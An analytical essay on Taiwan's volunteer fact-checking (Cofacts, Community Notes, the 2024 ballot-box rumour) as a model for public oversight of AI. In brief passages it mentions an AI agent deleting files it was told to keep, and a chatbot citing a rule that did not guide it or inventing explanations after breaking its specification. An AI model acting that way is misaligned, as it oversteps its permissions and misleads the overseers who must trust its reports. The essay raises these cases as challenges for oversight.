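# Civil society counter-disinformation networks as a model for distributed AI oversight

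## The networks, AI oversight and the proposal to connect them

Civil society counter-disinformation networks are groups of volunteers who find false or misleading claims online and publish corrections. Cofacts, a Taiwanese project, answers questions about messages that circulate in private chat groups. Community Notes, a feature of the social media platform X, lets users attach short corrections to other people's posts. In both, ordinary users do work that journalists or company staff used to do.

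Some writers want the public to oversee artificial intelligence in a similar way. One of them, Audrey Tang, takes Community Notes as a model. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister from 2016 to 2024 and is now its cyber ambassador-at-large. Such proposals are forms of distributed AI oversight, in which many independent people and groups, not only developers or one regulator, find, judge and correct AI behaviour.

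### Why false claims in private chats are hard to see

Fact-checking means comparing a claim with the evidence and publishing a verdict along with the sources. *Checking Facts by a Bot* (Lee, 2024) traces the practice to American journalists who checked public figures' statements in the early 2000s. After 2016 many organisations also began checking online rumours, whose authors are mostly unknown. In crowdsourced fact-checking, volunteers rather than employed journalists write or rate the answers.

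Much of Taiwan's conversation happens in private chats, which fact-checkers cannot read as they can a politician's speech or a public post. The messaging app LINE has 22 million users there, according to LY Corporation's *How Accurate Is This Information?* (2025), in a population of about 23 million. LINE encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a chat can read them. Even the operator of such an app cannot see the content, which makes false messages hard to find or label, according to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022). Nieman Lab's *Line is another chat app rife with spam, scams, and bad information* (2018) raised early on the difficulty that people outside a group do not see its messages. Members can forward a message to another group in seconds, and the people who receive it there have no easy way to trace where it began. Tang has described this as a problem of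 timing, because a false story may already be spreading too fast to catch once it escapes the closed groups.

Researchers cannot easily see the messages in LINE groups either. A team from National Taiwan University and Academia Sinica surveyed 2,755 residents in October 2025 and studied the groups indirectly, by asking which kinds seemed most prone to misinformation. *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026) reports that respondents worried most about groups without active moderation. The survey measured people's beliefs about these groups, which nobody can easily check against the messages themselves.

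Encryption prevents fact-checkers from reading private messages, so they run tiplines, accounts to which users forward anything they doubt. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared the tips that one WhatsApp tipline received during India's 2019 national election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tipline covered the most popular content well, and often received most of it before it appeared in the public groups. The comparison necessarily leaves out messages that stayed in small private groups and that no one forwarded to the tipline.

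### g0v, Cofacts and Community Notes

Cofacts grew out of g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a civic technology community that started in Taiwan in 2012. The name replaces the "o" in "gov" with a zero to suggest rethinking government from scratch. Every two months the community holds a hackathon, a one- or two-day event where people propose projects and recruit volunteers. It releases the results under open licences so that others can build on them. Most early members were software engineers, but over 60% of participants now have no technical background. The government noticed the community during the Sunflower occupation of 2014, when protesters held the parliament for three weeks. The following year, several contributors worked with officials to start vTaiwan, a platform for public participation in policy (Bowlsby 2019, *g0v*).

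g0v describes itself as decentralised. A network is decentralised to the extent that its members choose their own work and reach their own judgements, without a central body to assign or approve them. In g0v every participant "proposes and decides what to work on". The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, whom Lee quotes, described open-source software projects in similar terms, as loosely connected people who cooperate "without relying on market signals or managerial commands".

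Cofacts began with a proposal at a g0v hackathon in late 2016 and went online in March 2017. LINE users forward suspicious messages to its chatbot, which sends back replies written by volunteers. The volunteers need no credentials, and one message can have several replies. In *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*, Chen (2026) contrasts this with the Taiwan FactCheck Center, where trained journalists follow set procedures and an editorial team makes the decisions. Despite Cofacts' openness, only about 12 volunteers answer messages in a given week, according to its own count, which Chen cites.

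Community Notes is far larger. Twitter, now X, launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write notes that add context to posts they find misleading, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to all users only if it passes a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes with support from people who usually disagree. By December 2024, about 930,000 people had written or rated at least one note, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) counted about 1.6 million notes by 227,702 authors in the first four years.

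Other platforms have copied the system. YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with its own version, according to ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*. TikTok added a version called Footnotes but kept its fact-checkers. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reported that Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, also as a step towards replacing professional checkers.

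Community Notes is only partly decentralised. Volunteers write and rate the notes, X publishes the algorithm and the data, and its staff cannot edit the notes. But the company sets the rules, designs the algorithm, decides who may contribute and owns the site on which the notes appear. At Cofacts, by contrast, volunteers help shape the rules, because they debate features and policies in open meetings and anyone may copy the code.

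### Who oversees AI systems now

Overseeing an AI system means finding out how it behaves, deciding whether that behaviour is acceptable, and changing the system or restricting its use if it is not. The behaviour may be as simple as a wrong answer about a medicine, or it may involve an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) deleting files it was instructed to leave alone.

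Developers do most of the work of AI oversight. They choose the training data, test a model before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and retrain or restrict the model when something goes wrong. Some also publish the rules a model should follow, in documents called, for example, a "constitution" or "model specification". Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and outside evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, run their own tests, though both often depend on the developer for early access. Users have the least formal role. They see how models behave every day and can complain to the developer or post a screenshot, but they have little say in what happens next.

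Outsiders cannot read chatbot conversations or LINE chats. LINE's operator cannot read its users' chats either, but a chatbot's developer usually can read its users' conversations. The developer is therefore often best placed to see the chatbot's failures, while everyone else depends on what users choose to share.

### Five tasks of an oversight network

Whether a network watches chat messages or AI systems, it has five tasks: noticing a possible problem, checking what happened, judging whether it was wrong, telling the people who need to know, and getting the problem corrected.

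| Task | Cofacts | Community Notes | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A LINE user doubts a message and forwards it | A user spots a misleading post | A user, tester or automated monitor meets odd behaviour |
| Checking | Volunteers look for sources | Note writers look for sources | Someone reproduces the behaviour and looks for its cause |
| Judging | Volunteers classify the message; readers rate the replies | Users rate the note; the algorithm scores it | Someone decides whether the behaviour breaks a rule or does harm |
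| Telling | The chatbot sends the replies | X displays the note under the post | The developer, and others at risk, learn of the fault |
| Correcting | The user may send the reply back to the group | The author may delete the post | The developer retrains, restricts or withdraws the system |

A network can be good at noticing problems but poor at checking them. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, studied tips that people sent to Indian fact-checkers around a set of state elections. Users flagged many claims, but around 66% of the tips fell outside the checkers' scope or lacked the information needed to settle them, and a new claim generally took a couple of days to debunk.

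Judging raises a different difficulty because there is more than one way to do it. Professional fact-checkers weigh a claim against evidence, while Community Notes relies on agreement among people with different views, a contrast that Mohammadi and colleagues take from earlier research. The two methods can give different results. In Mohammadi and colleagues' four-year record, the post with the most notes was Donald Trump's mugshot of August 2023, and none of its 90 notes had received enough agreement to appear.

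Neither network can carry out the last task itself. Cofacts has no power over a message in somebody's chat, and X leaves up posts that have notes unless they break its rules. The volunteers can inform people, but someone else has to act, and when a model runs on a company's own servers, the company has to do it.

### Tang's argument, step by step

Tang argued for public steering in a November 2025 guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*. "Alignment" means making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Tang starts by observing that values conflict and that the right balance depends on the setting. For example, a system that puts freedom of expression first may be easier to use for scams.

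At present a few private companies strike that balance. They select the training data, set the objectives and define what counts as aligned. They publish general principles but interpret and enforce them in private, and when a model does something unexpected, they patch it according to their own view of the risk. Tang sees no principled reason to think such a small group can decide for every society. The supporting evidence is a chart that compares a GPT model's answers to questions of value with those of people in different countries. The match weakens as a country's cultural distance from the United States grows. This is decent evidence that the model leans toward the values of the United States and culturally similar countries, but it doesn't show that public participation is the remedy, since a developer might also reduce the lean with broader training data.

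Tang then draws a comparison with social media, recalling that in the 2010s platforms had central teams write global rules and enforce them with automated filters and human reviewers. Tang thinks this was bound to fail because a handful of people cannot judge billions of posts across cultures, and cites Facebook's failure to stem the Myanmar military's disinformation against the Rohingya. Community Notes then shifted judgement to volunteers, whose notes appear only when people with differing views find them helpful. Tang concedes that the system is "far from perfect" but gives no figures on its performance.

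This is the weakest step in the argument. Community Notes took over only part of moderation. It adds context to posts, while X still enforces its own rules about what must come down. Myanmar is also an awkward example. Central moderation failed there, but a notes system would have been a poor replacement by the reasoning of the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict, partly because armed groups or state actors could game the ratings.

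From the social media case Tang concludes that the people whom AI affects should have a structured part in steering it, and proposes three ways to arrange this:

- Companies would publish their specifications and have models cite the clause behind an answer, so that journalists and researchers could test whether the companies keep their promises.
- Laws would let users take their data to a rival service, as Utah's Digital Choice Act does for social media, which would make careless companies lose customers.
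- Communities would have smaller assistants of their own, which learn from feedback that rewards answers people with opposing views find reasonable.

One difficulty with the citation idea is that a model could cite a clause that did not guide its answer. Tang partly acknowledges this in *Communal AI for a Plural World*, a speech given the same month. There, Tang said that a chatbot that has broken its specification may invent an explanation when asked for one. Tang proposes using separate models to check a chatbot's output against a community's own policy and show their reasoning. However, the reasoning these models show may not be the reasoning that produced their verdict.

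### Two claims that need different evidence

Tang argues that the public should decide what AI systems may do and that it can detect when those systems go wrong. The claim about values is clearest in the speech, where Tang speaks of "deciding with the public where to draw the red line" and offers a Taiwanese citizens' assembly on deepfake scam advertising as proof. The claim about detection is clearest in an interview in *Democratization*, where Tang (2026) argues that no single ministry can monitor millions of AI agents, so civil society organisations must serve as auditors and red teamers, who deliberately attack a system to expose its faults.

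Decisions about values cannot be checked against a set of correct answers, so they are judged by whether the participants resemble the people affected, whether they understood the choice, and whether others accept the result. A well-run assembly can provide evidence on all three. Detection can be scored more directly, because the agent either deleted the files or did not, and one can count how many such failures a group caught, how quickly, and how many false alarms it raised. The record of Cofacts and Community Notes is relevant to this claim about detection, but the assembly's is not, because residents who agree on a strict rule for advertisements have not shown that they can recognise a fake one. In the October 2025 survey, over 70% of respondents were confident that they could identify false content made with AI, but Sung notes that even people who work against fraud for a living admit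 that they can struggle to do so in real time.

Community Notes falls between the two claims because its ratings measure agreement. Agreement is much of what a decision about values needs, but it helps with detection only so far as it tracks the truth. The Oversight Board lists among the system's assumptions that contributors are diverse, independent and honest, and that their consensus "can reliably approximate accuracy". People from opposite political camps can all find a chatbot's answer about a drug dose reasonable even when the dose is wrong.

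## How Cofacts collects and answers suspicious messages

### From a forwarded message to a stored answer

Cofacts learns of a rumour only when a LINE user doubts a message and forwards it to the chatbot. The anthropologist Mei-chun Lee, who attended the project's meetings and volunteer sessions, tried this with a real rumour from among her friends and described the exchange in *Checking Facts by a Bot*. The message warned that California would legalise recreational marijuana the next day and that shops were selling sweets and drinks containing it, labelled "THC". It also said that anyone who took them to Singapore, Malaysia or the Philippines risked a death sentence.

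The chatbot searched its database and returned two near matches, plus an option for users who think neither fits. Lee picked one that was almost identical except that it named Canada. Two volunteers had answered it. One labelled it misinformation, and the other thought it was not a matter for fact-checking. Lee opened the first answer, which 169 readers had marked as useful and four as not useful. In it, the volunteer explained, with a link, that Canadian shops need government permission to sell marijuana and that ordinary supermarkets do not stock food containing it. The chatbot then asked whether the answer had helped and suggested forwarding it to the chat where the rumour had appeared. The process took a few clicks, but because the answer dealt with Canada, Lee still had to judge how much of it applied to California.

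If no stored message matches, the user can submit the new one to the public database, where it becomes a request. Until someone answers it, other users who forward the same message add their own requests, one per person, and can say why they want it checked. According to Cofacts' description of its data, volunteers can rate whether those reasons make sense.

Volunteers choose which requests to answer on the website. To answer one, they choose a label, write a short explanation and add references. The four labels mean that the message contains true information, contains misinformation, contains personal opinion, or is not a matter for fact-checking. In 2017 the explanation could be at most 140 characters so that it would fit on a phone. Lee's first answer took about twenty minutes. The message claimed that a video showed Korean restaurants making vegetables out of chemicals. After several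 searches, Lee found a news site that had used the same footage to introduce food models in Japan.

As soon as a volunteer publishes an answer, the chatbot can send it to the people who asked. It uses a notification feature that LINE normally charges for but gave to Cofacts free, the founders told Stempeck (2023) in *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts*. When the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, for example, Cofacts used the feature to follow up with people who had asked about rumours of her ties to local parties.

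Readers and other volunteers then vote on whether the answer is useful and can explain their vote. The votes help people choose among answers, but Cofacts shows answers without requiring a minimum score. Community Notes, by contrast, hides a note until its bridging algorithm finds enough agreement. Cofacts therefore gets an answer to people sooner, but the first readers receive it before anyone else has checked it.

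The answer stays in the database for the next person who forwards the message. Volunteers can attach an existing answer to similar messages. Cofacts counts the votes separately for each pairing of message and answer, because an answer that suits one version of a rumour may be wrong for another.

### Why stored answers matter more than fast writing

Johnson Liang, the programmer who co-founded Cofacts, designed it to reuse answers. He had seen the administrators' view of MyGoPen, another Taiwanese fact-checking account on LINE, where staff were struggling to reply one by one to many people who had sent the same few messages. Liang first tried a chatbot that searched the web automatically, but it often returned pages as unreliable as the rumours. So the team asked volunteers to write the answers and used the chatbot to send them whenever the same messages came in again.

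Nieman Lab reported that Cofacts received more than 46,000 messages in three months of 2018, and that the chatbot answered 35,180 of them, about three quarters, with replies it already had. Faster writing by volunteers could have helped only the people who sent the remaining quarter. The longer record is similar. People had sent the chatbot 734,938 messages by the end of April 2021. *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) used a copy of the database obtained that July, which held a little over 60,000 separate requests. People had therefore forwarded roughly twelve messages for every request that volunteers had to deal with.

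Stored answers also reach people who never use the chatbot. In the month in mid-2022 when Stempeck interviewed the founders, more than 500,000 people found Cofacts through its website, and about 57,000 used it on LINE. Anyone may reuse the database. Cofacts says the database's users include investigative journalists, researchers, and the fact-checking chatbots of the security company Trend Micro and the Taiwanese software firm Gogolook. In September 2024, the downloadable dataset had 13.8 million rows of messages, answers, votes and daily visits, according to Cofacts' page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face.

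Reusing answers doesn't help the first person to ask about a new rumour, who has to wait for a volunteer. It relies on the search finding the right match, which is harder when a rumour moves from text into a screenshot or video. By 2024 Cofacts could also compare images, audio and video (Taiwan Insight, *How Cofacts is Combating Disinformation through Civic Collaboration*, 2024). The comparison needs a transcript of the image or video. On 18 January 2026, a developer noticed that no image or video had been transcribed since the start of the month, so matching had probably stopped working for these files (project chat archived by g0v, 2026). Transcription failed because the developer had accidentally renamed a few settings while copying a file, and the repair took less than an hour. Forwarding still worked during those two and a half weeks, which may be why nobody noticed sooner.

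### Why one message can have several answers

Cofacts has no editor to choose the best answer. Liang told Nieman Lab that screening volunteers would have meant spending time designing the rules, building them into the system, and defending them against people who objected. It was simpler to let anyone who disliked an answer write another one.

The founders also think this helps readers, since a volunteer who finds an existing answer unconvincing can write another with different sources or a friendlier tone. Votes and comments then show which version works better. Cofacts encourages volunteers to write as they would to friends and family, because long, formal articles work poorly in a chat and some users have lost trust in the media.

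Some messages also mix different kinds of claims, so two volunteers can reasonably label them differently. Cofacts added the label for personal opinion in August 2017 after volunteers kept meeting messages they disagreed with but could not disprove. Many concerned disputed subjects such as same-sex marriage. Liang explained at the time that telling volunteers to skip these messages would not have helped, because each one would have stayed in the queue for the next volunteer. The new label let volunteers close the request and point the reader to other views.

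These choices reflect a particular idea of objectivity. Liang has said that Cofacts "is not a place of absolute truth" and compares it to Wikipedia, whose neutrality policy is to represent all significant published views fairly. Lee links this to the philosopher Donna Haraway, who argued that people always know the world from a particular position. On this view, a checker becomes more objective by showing the sources and leaving the answer open to challenge, while an institution's name on the verdict adds little. Cofacts likewise warns in its documentation that answers may contain errors and that users should treat them as different points of view on a message, not as the truth.

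Lee also found that people use the answers less modestly than the volunteers present them. One volunteer liked being able to correct relatives in a family chat by forwarding "what the bot says", without telling them that they were wrong. Lee sees younger people using the chatbot to challenge their parents' authority, often in support of a view they already held. To an older relative, the correction may look like a verdict from a machine, although the volunteers present themselves as one voice among many. Older relatives are also less likely to respond with an answer of their own, because writing for Cofacts takes skill at searching the web, which excludes many older users.

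Competing answers seem to be fairly rare. Zhao and Naaman looked at 643 requests that had clear true or false labels and could be paired with a professional check. About 61% had one answer and 28% had two. The volunteers' labels all agreed on 615 of the requests. Most people who ask about a message therefore receive one person's judgement, and the votes are the only visible check on it.

### How fast and accurate the volunteers were

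Zhao and Naaman compared volunteers with professional fact-checkers in real use, since most earlier studies of crowdsourced fact-checking had recruited people for experiments. They took the Cofacts database up to mid-2021 and collected 2,631 articles from two professional services, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. A program then paired requests and articles that had similar wording and appeared within 45 days of each other. Two native speakers checked 200 of these pairs. Of the 100 that the program had scored as most similar, 98 concerned the same claim. The study itself used a looser threshold, so a somewhat larger share of its pairs may be wrong.

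To compare speed, Zhao and Naaman measured response times from when the first request reached Cofacts. They excluded claims that professionals had already checked by then, which left 879 cases. Cofacts answered first in 754 of them, or 86%, and its lead was often more than a few hours. By calendar day, Cofacts was at least a day ahead in 618 cases, both sides answered on the same day in 196, and the professionals were ahead in 65. The professionals answered first in a larger share of the claims that neither side had answered within 24 hours, which may be the harder ones.

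This is good evidence that volunteers can respond quickly to something new, but it doesn't show that they usually respond before professionals. Zhao and Naaman also found 897 pairs in which the professional article was published before anyone asked Cofacts. When those are included, the professionals published first in more than half of all the pairs. Measuring response times from the Cofacts request also favours Cofacts, because the professionals may not yet have heard of the rumour.

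The professionals' earlier work helps explain the volunteers' speed. In 454 of those 897 pairs, the volunteer linked to the professional article. The median time to an answer was 17 minutes when a professional check already existed, and about 12 hours longer when none ever appeared. The 17 minutes include the time a person took to find and attach the right article, but exclude the chatbot's instant replies from its stock of answers. Zhao and Naaman warn that the existing checks may not explain the whole gap, since professionals may also avoid the trickiest claims.

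To compare accuracy, the researchers treated the professionals' verdicts as correct and kept only claims that volunteers had judged first, so the volunteers could not have copied the professionals. The labels agreed in 317 of 321 cases (98.8%). The four disagreements were mild. In one, both sides were right about a haze warning but wrote about it at different times. In another, a volunteer confirmed that a medical technology was on the market, while MyGoPen confirmed that a particular hospital did not have it.

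The figure is less impressive than it looks, because 309 of the 321 claims were false, and answering "false" every time would have matched the professionals in 96.3% of cases. The volunteers did recognise all 12 true claims, but that is a small number. They regularly deal with true messages, and across the whole database they labelled 22.2% of their answers as containing correct information. It is still largely unknown how often they wrongly reject a true message that looks suspicious, an error that can matter as much as a missed rumour to anyone who relies on them.

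Only 2.4% of the volunteers' checks had a professional counterpart, while 46.4% of the professionals' articles had a volunteer one. Much of this gap exists because the volunteers had written more than 55,000 answers, but it still means that nobody has compared the great majority of their work with anything. The unmatched answers probably also differ from the matched ones. Professional articles covered about 10% of the Cofacts requests on Covid-19 but under 2% of those on politics and parties, where volunteers' own views are likely to matter more. The accuracy test also left out about a third of all answers because they carried one of the two labels that don't indicate whether a message is true.

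Seven Taiwanese graduate students also rated answers to 40 false stories without knowing who had written the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the professionals' answers as more objective (4.16 against 3.79) and more persuasive (4.14 against 3.83), but the volunteers' answers as slightly clearer (4.24 against 4.01). The differences are small, and students at a prestigious university probably don't read the answers the way the average LINE user does.

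### Nine accounts wrote four fifths of the answers

By mid-2021, 1,823 people had answered at least one request on Cofacts, but 1,102 of them had done so only once. A single account, active since the project began, had written about 48% of all answers. Eight more accounts had written about 33%. Zhao and Naaman compared how quickly these groups worked:

| | Most active account | Next eight accounts | Everyone else |
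|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 29,251 | 19,558 | 11,355 |
| Within one hour | 18.5% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
| After more than a day | 40.6% | 39.0% | 61.0% |

The occasional volunteers were slower than the nine busiest accounts, but still faster than the professionals in over 80% of the cases that no professional had checked beforehand. So without those accounts, Cofacts could probably still answer some new rumours before the professionals did. But it would lose four fifths of its output, and many more people would never get an answer.

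Zhao and Naaman's accuracy result mostly reflects the judgement of the same few experienced volunteers. Of the 363 answers behind it, the busiest account wrote 222 and the next eight wrote 75. Zhao and Naaman acknowledge this and distinguish two ways of using a crowd: averaging the opinions of many ordinary people in the hope that their errors cancel out, or letting anyone take part and relying on the dedicated few who stay. Cofacts takes the second approach, so its record provides little evidence about whether large groups are wise.

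Cofacts is decentralised in the sense that nobody assigns the busiest volunteer's work or approves the answers, and any newcomer may contradict them through the same chatbot. But it mostly isn't decentralised in the sense that many people have examined each claim independently. One person's blind spot can affect half of the database until someone else happens to check.

Cofacts has tried from the start to recruit more regular volunteers. It holds meetups every two months and runs training workshops. At a meetup Lee attended in November 2017, 18 volunteers working in teams cleared 123 rumours in an afternoon. Lee, who had no medical training, kept turning to two medical students for help with health rumours, help that volunteers working alone at home don't have. Two of the project's developers, Johnson and Su (2026), said in their August 2026 talk, *Open-Source Practices Against Information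 Manipulation*, that fear of making a mistake still paralyses newcomers and quickly leads to self-doubt and burnout.

The current number of active volunteers is unclear. The weekly count of about 12 that Chen cites comes from Cofacts' home page, which also lists about 250 new messages a week from around 210 people. Nieman Lab printed the same message and volunteer figures in August 2018, so they describe the project as it was then. The message figure was close to the long-run average, since 60,000 requests between March 2017 and July 2021 come to roughly 260 a week.

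### Who runs Cofacts and who pays for it

The volunteers' open meetings also cover funding proposals, according to Chen, and Cofacts publishes the notes. People choose tasks that suit their skills and interests, and long-serving members become informal leaders. Liang's co-founder told Stempeck that a new user has as much authority as she does. This is true of writing answers but less true of running the system. A small working group can block a user and hide everything that person has submitted, though it publishes its reasons. The servers also depend on very few people. One morning in January 2026, the search database ran out of memory, and the system restarted it about three minutes after the first report. Someone restarted another component by hand, and the service was stable again ten minutes after the first report.

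The team was slow to make rules against abuse. In 2018 it admitted that it had no defence against malicious volunteers or armies of automated accounts. The following year someone flooded the answers to one hoax with spam, and readers solved the problem by voting a better answer to the top. In early 2020 voting was not enough to deal with an answer that swore at users without checking anything. The team removed it and published a removal procedure, but did not define which kinds of answers could be removed. Liang argued that if Cofacts became corrupt, anyone could copy the code and data and start again. This is only a partial safeguard, because a copy would start without the volunteers or the people who have added the chatbot on LINE.

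Cofacts began with a grant from g0v, according to a profile by Rights CoLab. It has no advertising or fees and relies on donations, occasional grants and unpaid work. It spends some of the money on small rewards for volunteers' outstanding work and on their travel expenses. In 2023 the core team founded the Taiwan Facts & Technology Association, a legal body that makes fundraising easier. Chen argues that nobody can buy or own Cofacts because it has no legal form, which is hard to reconcile with the founding of the association. The open licences are a better reason to think that no buyer could restrict access to the work.

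Cofacts has struggled to raise money because of its independence. Joining the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies professional organisations, would bring in funds, but the network usually expects members to employ paid journalists. In 2022 Cofacts was still trying to qualify, and its founders were worried about how long the project could last. Cofacts has accepted no money from the large platforms, though LINE gives it free notifications and a premium account, both valuable. Chen finds that LINE has no influence on what the volunteers write, but Cofacts reaches its users through LINE's app and would be much less useful if LINE withdrew this support.

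### What language models do in Cofacts now

Cofacts now uses language models at several points between the forwarded message and the answer. Google's Gemini helps produce the transcripts that make images and videos searchable. A model also writes a first comment on messages that no volunteer has answered. In 2026, for instance, someone submitted a claim that LINE would stop letting users upload videos to the notes section of ordinary chats from 27 April. The Cofacts page showed no human answers, only a comment labelled as automated analysis. The comment pointed out that the message gave no official source and advised readers to look for an announcement from LINE. The advice is sensible but would suit almost any rumour about a company, and it does not tell the reader whether the claim is true.

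Cofacts also has a newer tool for its volunteers, Cofacts.ai, which it describes as a chat assistant in which several AI agents research a claim, verify sources and help write an answer. It could shorten the twenty minutes Lee needed, and a nervous newcomer might find it easier to start with a draft than with an empty box. Johnson and Su, who say that generative AI has also made checking much harder, want it to be an "assistant" and not a "replacement". However, if most volunteers start from the same model's draft, their answers will be less independent of one another than the number of volunteers suggests.

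## How Taiwan's volunteers, professionals, government and platforms share the work

Cofacts volunteers often answer quickly because a professional has already checked the claim. The professionals depend especially on readers who send in rumours and officials who can confirm what happened. Nobody directs this network, and its members cooperate mostly by reusing what the others publish.

### Who does what

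Taiwan's two main professional fact-checking services are the Taiwan FactCheck Center, a non-profit, and MyGoPen, which Charles Yeh started because online rumours kept confusing his relatives (Klepper and Wu, 2024, *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation*). These services cover more health and international stories than Cofacts volunteers, who deal more with regional politics and small scams, according to *Crowd-sourced fact-checking fights misinformation in Taiwan*, Cornell University's summary of Zhao and Naaman's study.

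Doublethink Lab, a research group, studies who spreads false stories and how. After the January 2024 presidential election, it reported that Chinese operations had become harder to recognise. Earlier material was often identifiable by its simplified characters or mainland vocabulary. But in a video from one Chinese-run Facebook page, a man with a Taiwanese accent claimed that a Taiwanese legislator had had an affair with a woman from China. This research can't replace fact-checking, because many false messages come from Taiwanese people and foreign accounts can post true information.

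LINE mainly helps fact-checks reach more people. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that the company agreed to cooperate after the government told it that false news had seriously harmed society. That year, LINE opened its own fact-checking account. Users forward messages to it, and it replies with verdicts from outside groups, including Cofacts and the two professional services.

Volunteers also supply information to the professionals. Cofacts co-founder Billion Lee says in *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* that Doublethink Lab uses the Cofacts database in its research. The Taiwan FactCheck Center credits Cofacts data for its weekly ranking of rumours.

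### The government's 60-minute target

Taiwan's ministries each answer rumours in their own field. *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, by the Taiwanese research group IORG, traces this arrangement to a cabinet task force in 2018. (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.) Local governments and law enforcement agencies have their own roles, so the official response is decentralised too. Since 2022 the government has shifted its priority towards fighting fraud.

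The best-known feature of the system is its speed. In an interview published in May 2019 by the press freedom group CPJ (2019), Tang said that each ministry had a team to respond to disinformation. If the team detected a campaign before it reached the public, it had 60 minutes to produce a story at least as convincing, such as a short film. Tang gave a slightly different account that December, in a transcript on SayIt (2019), an archive of Tang's conversations, saying that humorous replies went out "within two hours, but now usually within an hour".

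Tang's example of a fast reply came from an election campaign in southern Taiwan, when a false story claimed that someone had dumped pomelos, a citrus fruit, in a reservoir. According to another transcript on SayIt (2019), the Council of Agriculture answered within 60 minutes. Tang recalled that it issued a press release and held a Facebook livestream in Taiwanese Hokkien, the first language of many older people in the south.

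Tang calls the use of jokes "humor over rumor". DFRLab's *Taiwan's battle against COVID-19 disinformation* (2020) recounts that people began hoarding toilet paper in early February 2020 because of a rumour that it was made from the same raw material as face masks. The government replied with a cartoon of the premier, Su Tseng-chang, wiggling his bottom, captioned with a reminder that everybody has only one. The joke gave people a reason to share the table beside it, which showed where the materials for each product came from.

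These times are a minister's claims, not measurements. Testing them would require knowing when each ministry first saw a rumour, when it replied, and which rumours it never answered. There is some reason to doubt them, because in June 2019, weeks after Tang described the 60-minute teams, the cabinet's spokeswoman, Kolas Yotaka, complained to reporters that agencies were still putting out "stiff, formulaic news releases". Even a reliable record of fast replies would not show how many people saw the replies or changed their minds.

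### A ballot-box rumour, from first sighting to correction

The presidential election of 13 January 2024 is better documented, because the fact-checkers dated their reports and described how they reached their verdicts. Lai Ching-te of the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) beat Hou You-ih of the Kuomintang (KMT) and Ko Wen-je of the Taiwan People's Party. That night, dozens of videos spread that seemed to show polling staff cheating. One appeared to show votes hidden under a false floor in a cardboard ballot box. The timeline below draws mainly on the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳影片「投票箱夾層有藏票,作票還擋拍」?* (2024).

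| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 January, before voting | Staff at a primary school in Pingtung County show voters the empty box and seal it. Someone doubts the seal underneath, so staff turn the box over and voters press on it. This probably tilts the loose board that stiffens the bottom. |
| 13 January, evening | Staff lay the box on its side so that observers can see the ballots come out. A 51-second clip of the tilted board spreads on TikTok and Facebook. |
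| The same night | The Taiwan FactCheck Center drafts a report but does not yet know where the clip comes from. |
| 14 January, morning | A county election official who has seen the clip questions the head of the polling station and an election monitor. |
| 14 January, afternoon | The fact-checkers, who have now traced the clip, interview the official. They publish their report the same day. |
| 15 January | The Central Election Commission holds a press conference on the fraud claims. |

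The correction took less than a day, and much of the work was finding the polling station. The layout of a tally sheet on the wall suggested that the station was in Pingtung. The fact-checkers then matched the curtains, blackboard, posters and staff clothing with a news report from the school. Official records for that station showed 104, 250 and 203 votes for the three candidates and two invalid ballots, which added up to the 559 ballots staff had handed out. A Cofacts volunteer later reused the professionals' explanation to answer a forwarded copy.

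Other corrections came faster. The Taiwan FactCheck Center published three reports on election night and two more the next day, according to its *【2024/1/15-2024/1/21】闢謠TOP10* (2024). One clip seemed to show staff ignoring votes for Ko, candidate number one. The microphone had in fact picked up a second team in the same room calling out votes for a different number one in the legislative race. *【謠言風向球】開票之夜民主當家 全民抓漏錯假訊息* (陳, 吳 and 邱, 2024) describes a similar clip that a reader sent the fact-checkers on election night in 2020. They noticed that the voice sometimes called "number four", although only three candidates were running for president.

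Compilations were much harder to answer. One YouTube video that began to circulate on 14 January strung together 28 clips and images and reached 2.05 million views. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's full reply, *【易生誤解】網傳影片「這不是作票!什麼才是作票」?* (2024), is dated 31 January, more than two weeks later. The Center identified the polling station in 16 of the items. Two of these showed the loose board again, and most of the others showed real mistakes that staff had corrected, such as a vote marked in the wrong column. The Center could not locate the other 12 because they contained too few clues.

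A volunteer handled the same video differently, answering the Cofacts message *2024國民黨、民進黨作票證據大集合,請大家轉傳* with a public spreadsheet that sorted all 28 items by the kind of lapse they showed. The volunteer labelled the message as misinformation but singled out two cases as more serious, because staff seemed to mark the tally without showing any ballots. The volunteer probably finished before the Center did, since the answer cites the Center's December guide but not its report of 31 January. People could use the spreadsheet early on to see which clips deserved concern, while the professionals established what had happened through interviews.

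### Whether the corrections worked

Wei-Ping Li, a research fellow at the Taiwan FactCheck Center, writes in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* (2024) that the claims receded within days. Li credits the open count, the fact-checkers, and the news outlets and YouTubers who passed on the corrections. That is plausible, but Li works for one of the organisations credited. Hou and Ko also conceded on election night, which had nothing to do with fact-checking and probably did much to calm things down.

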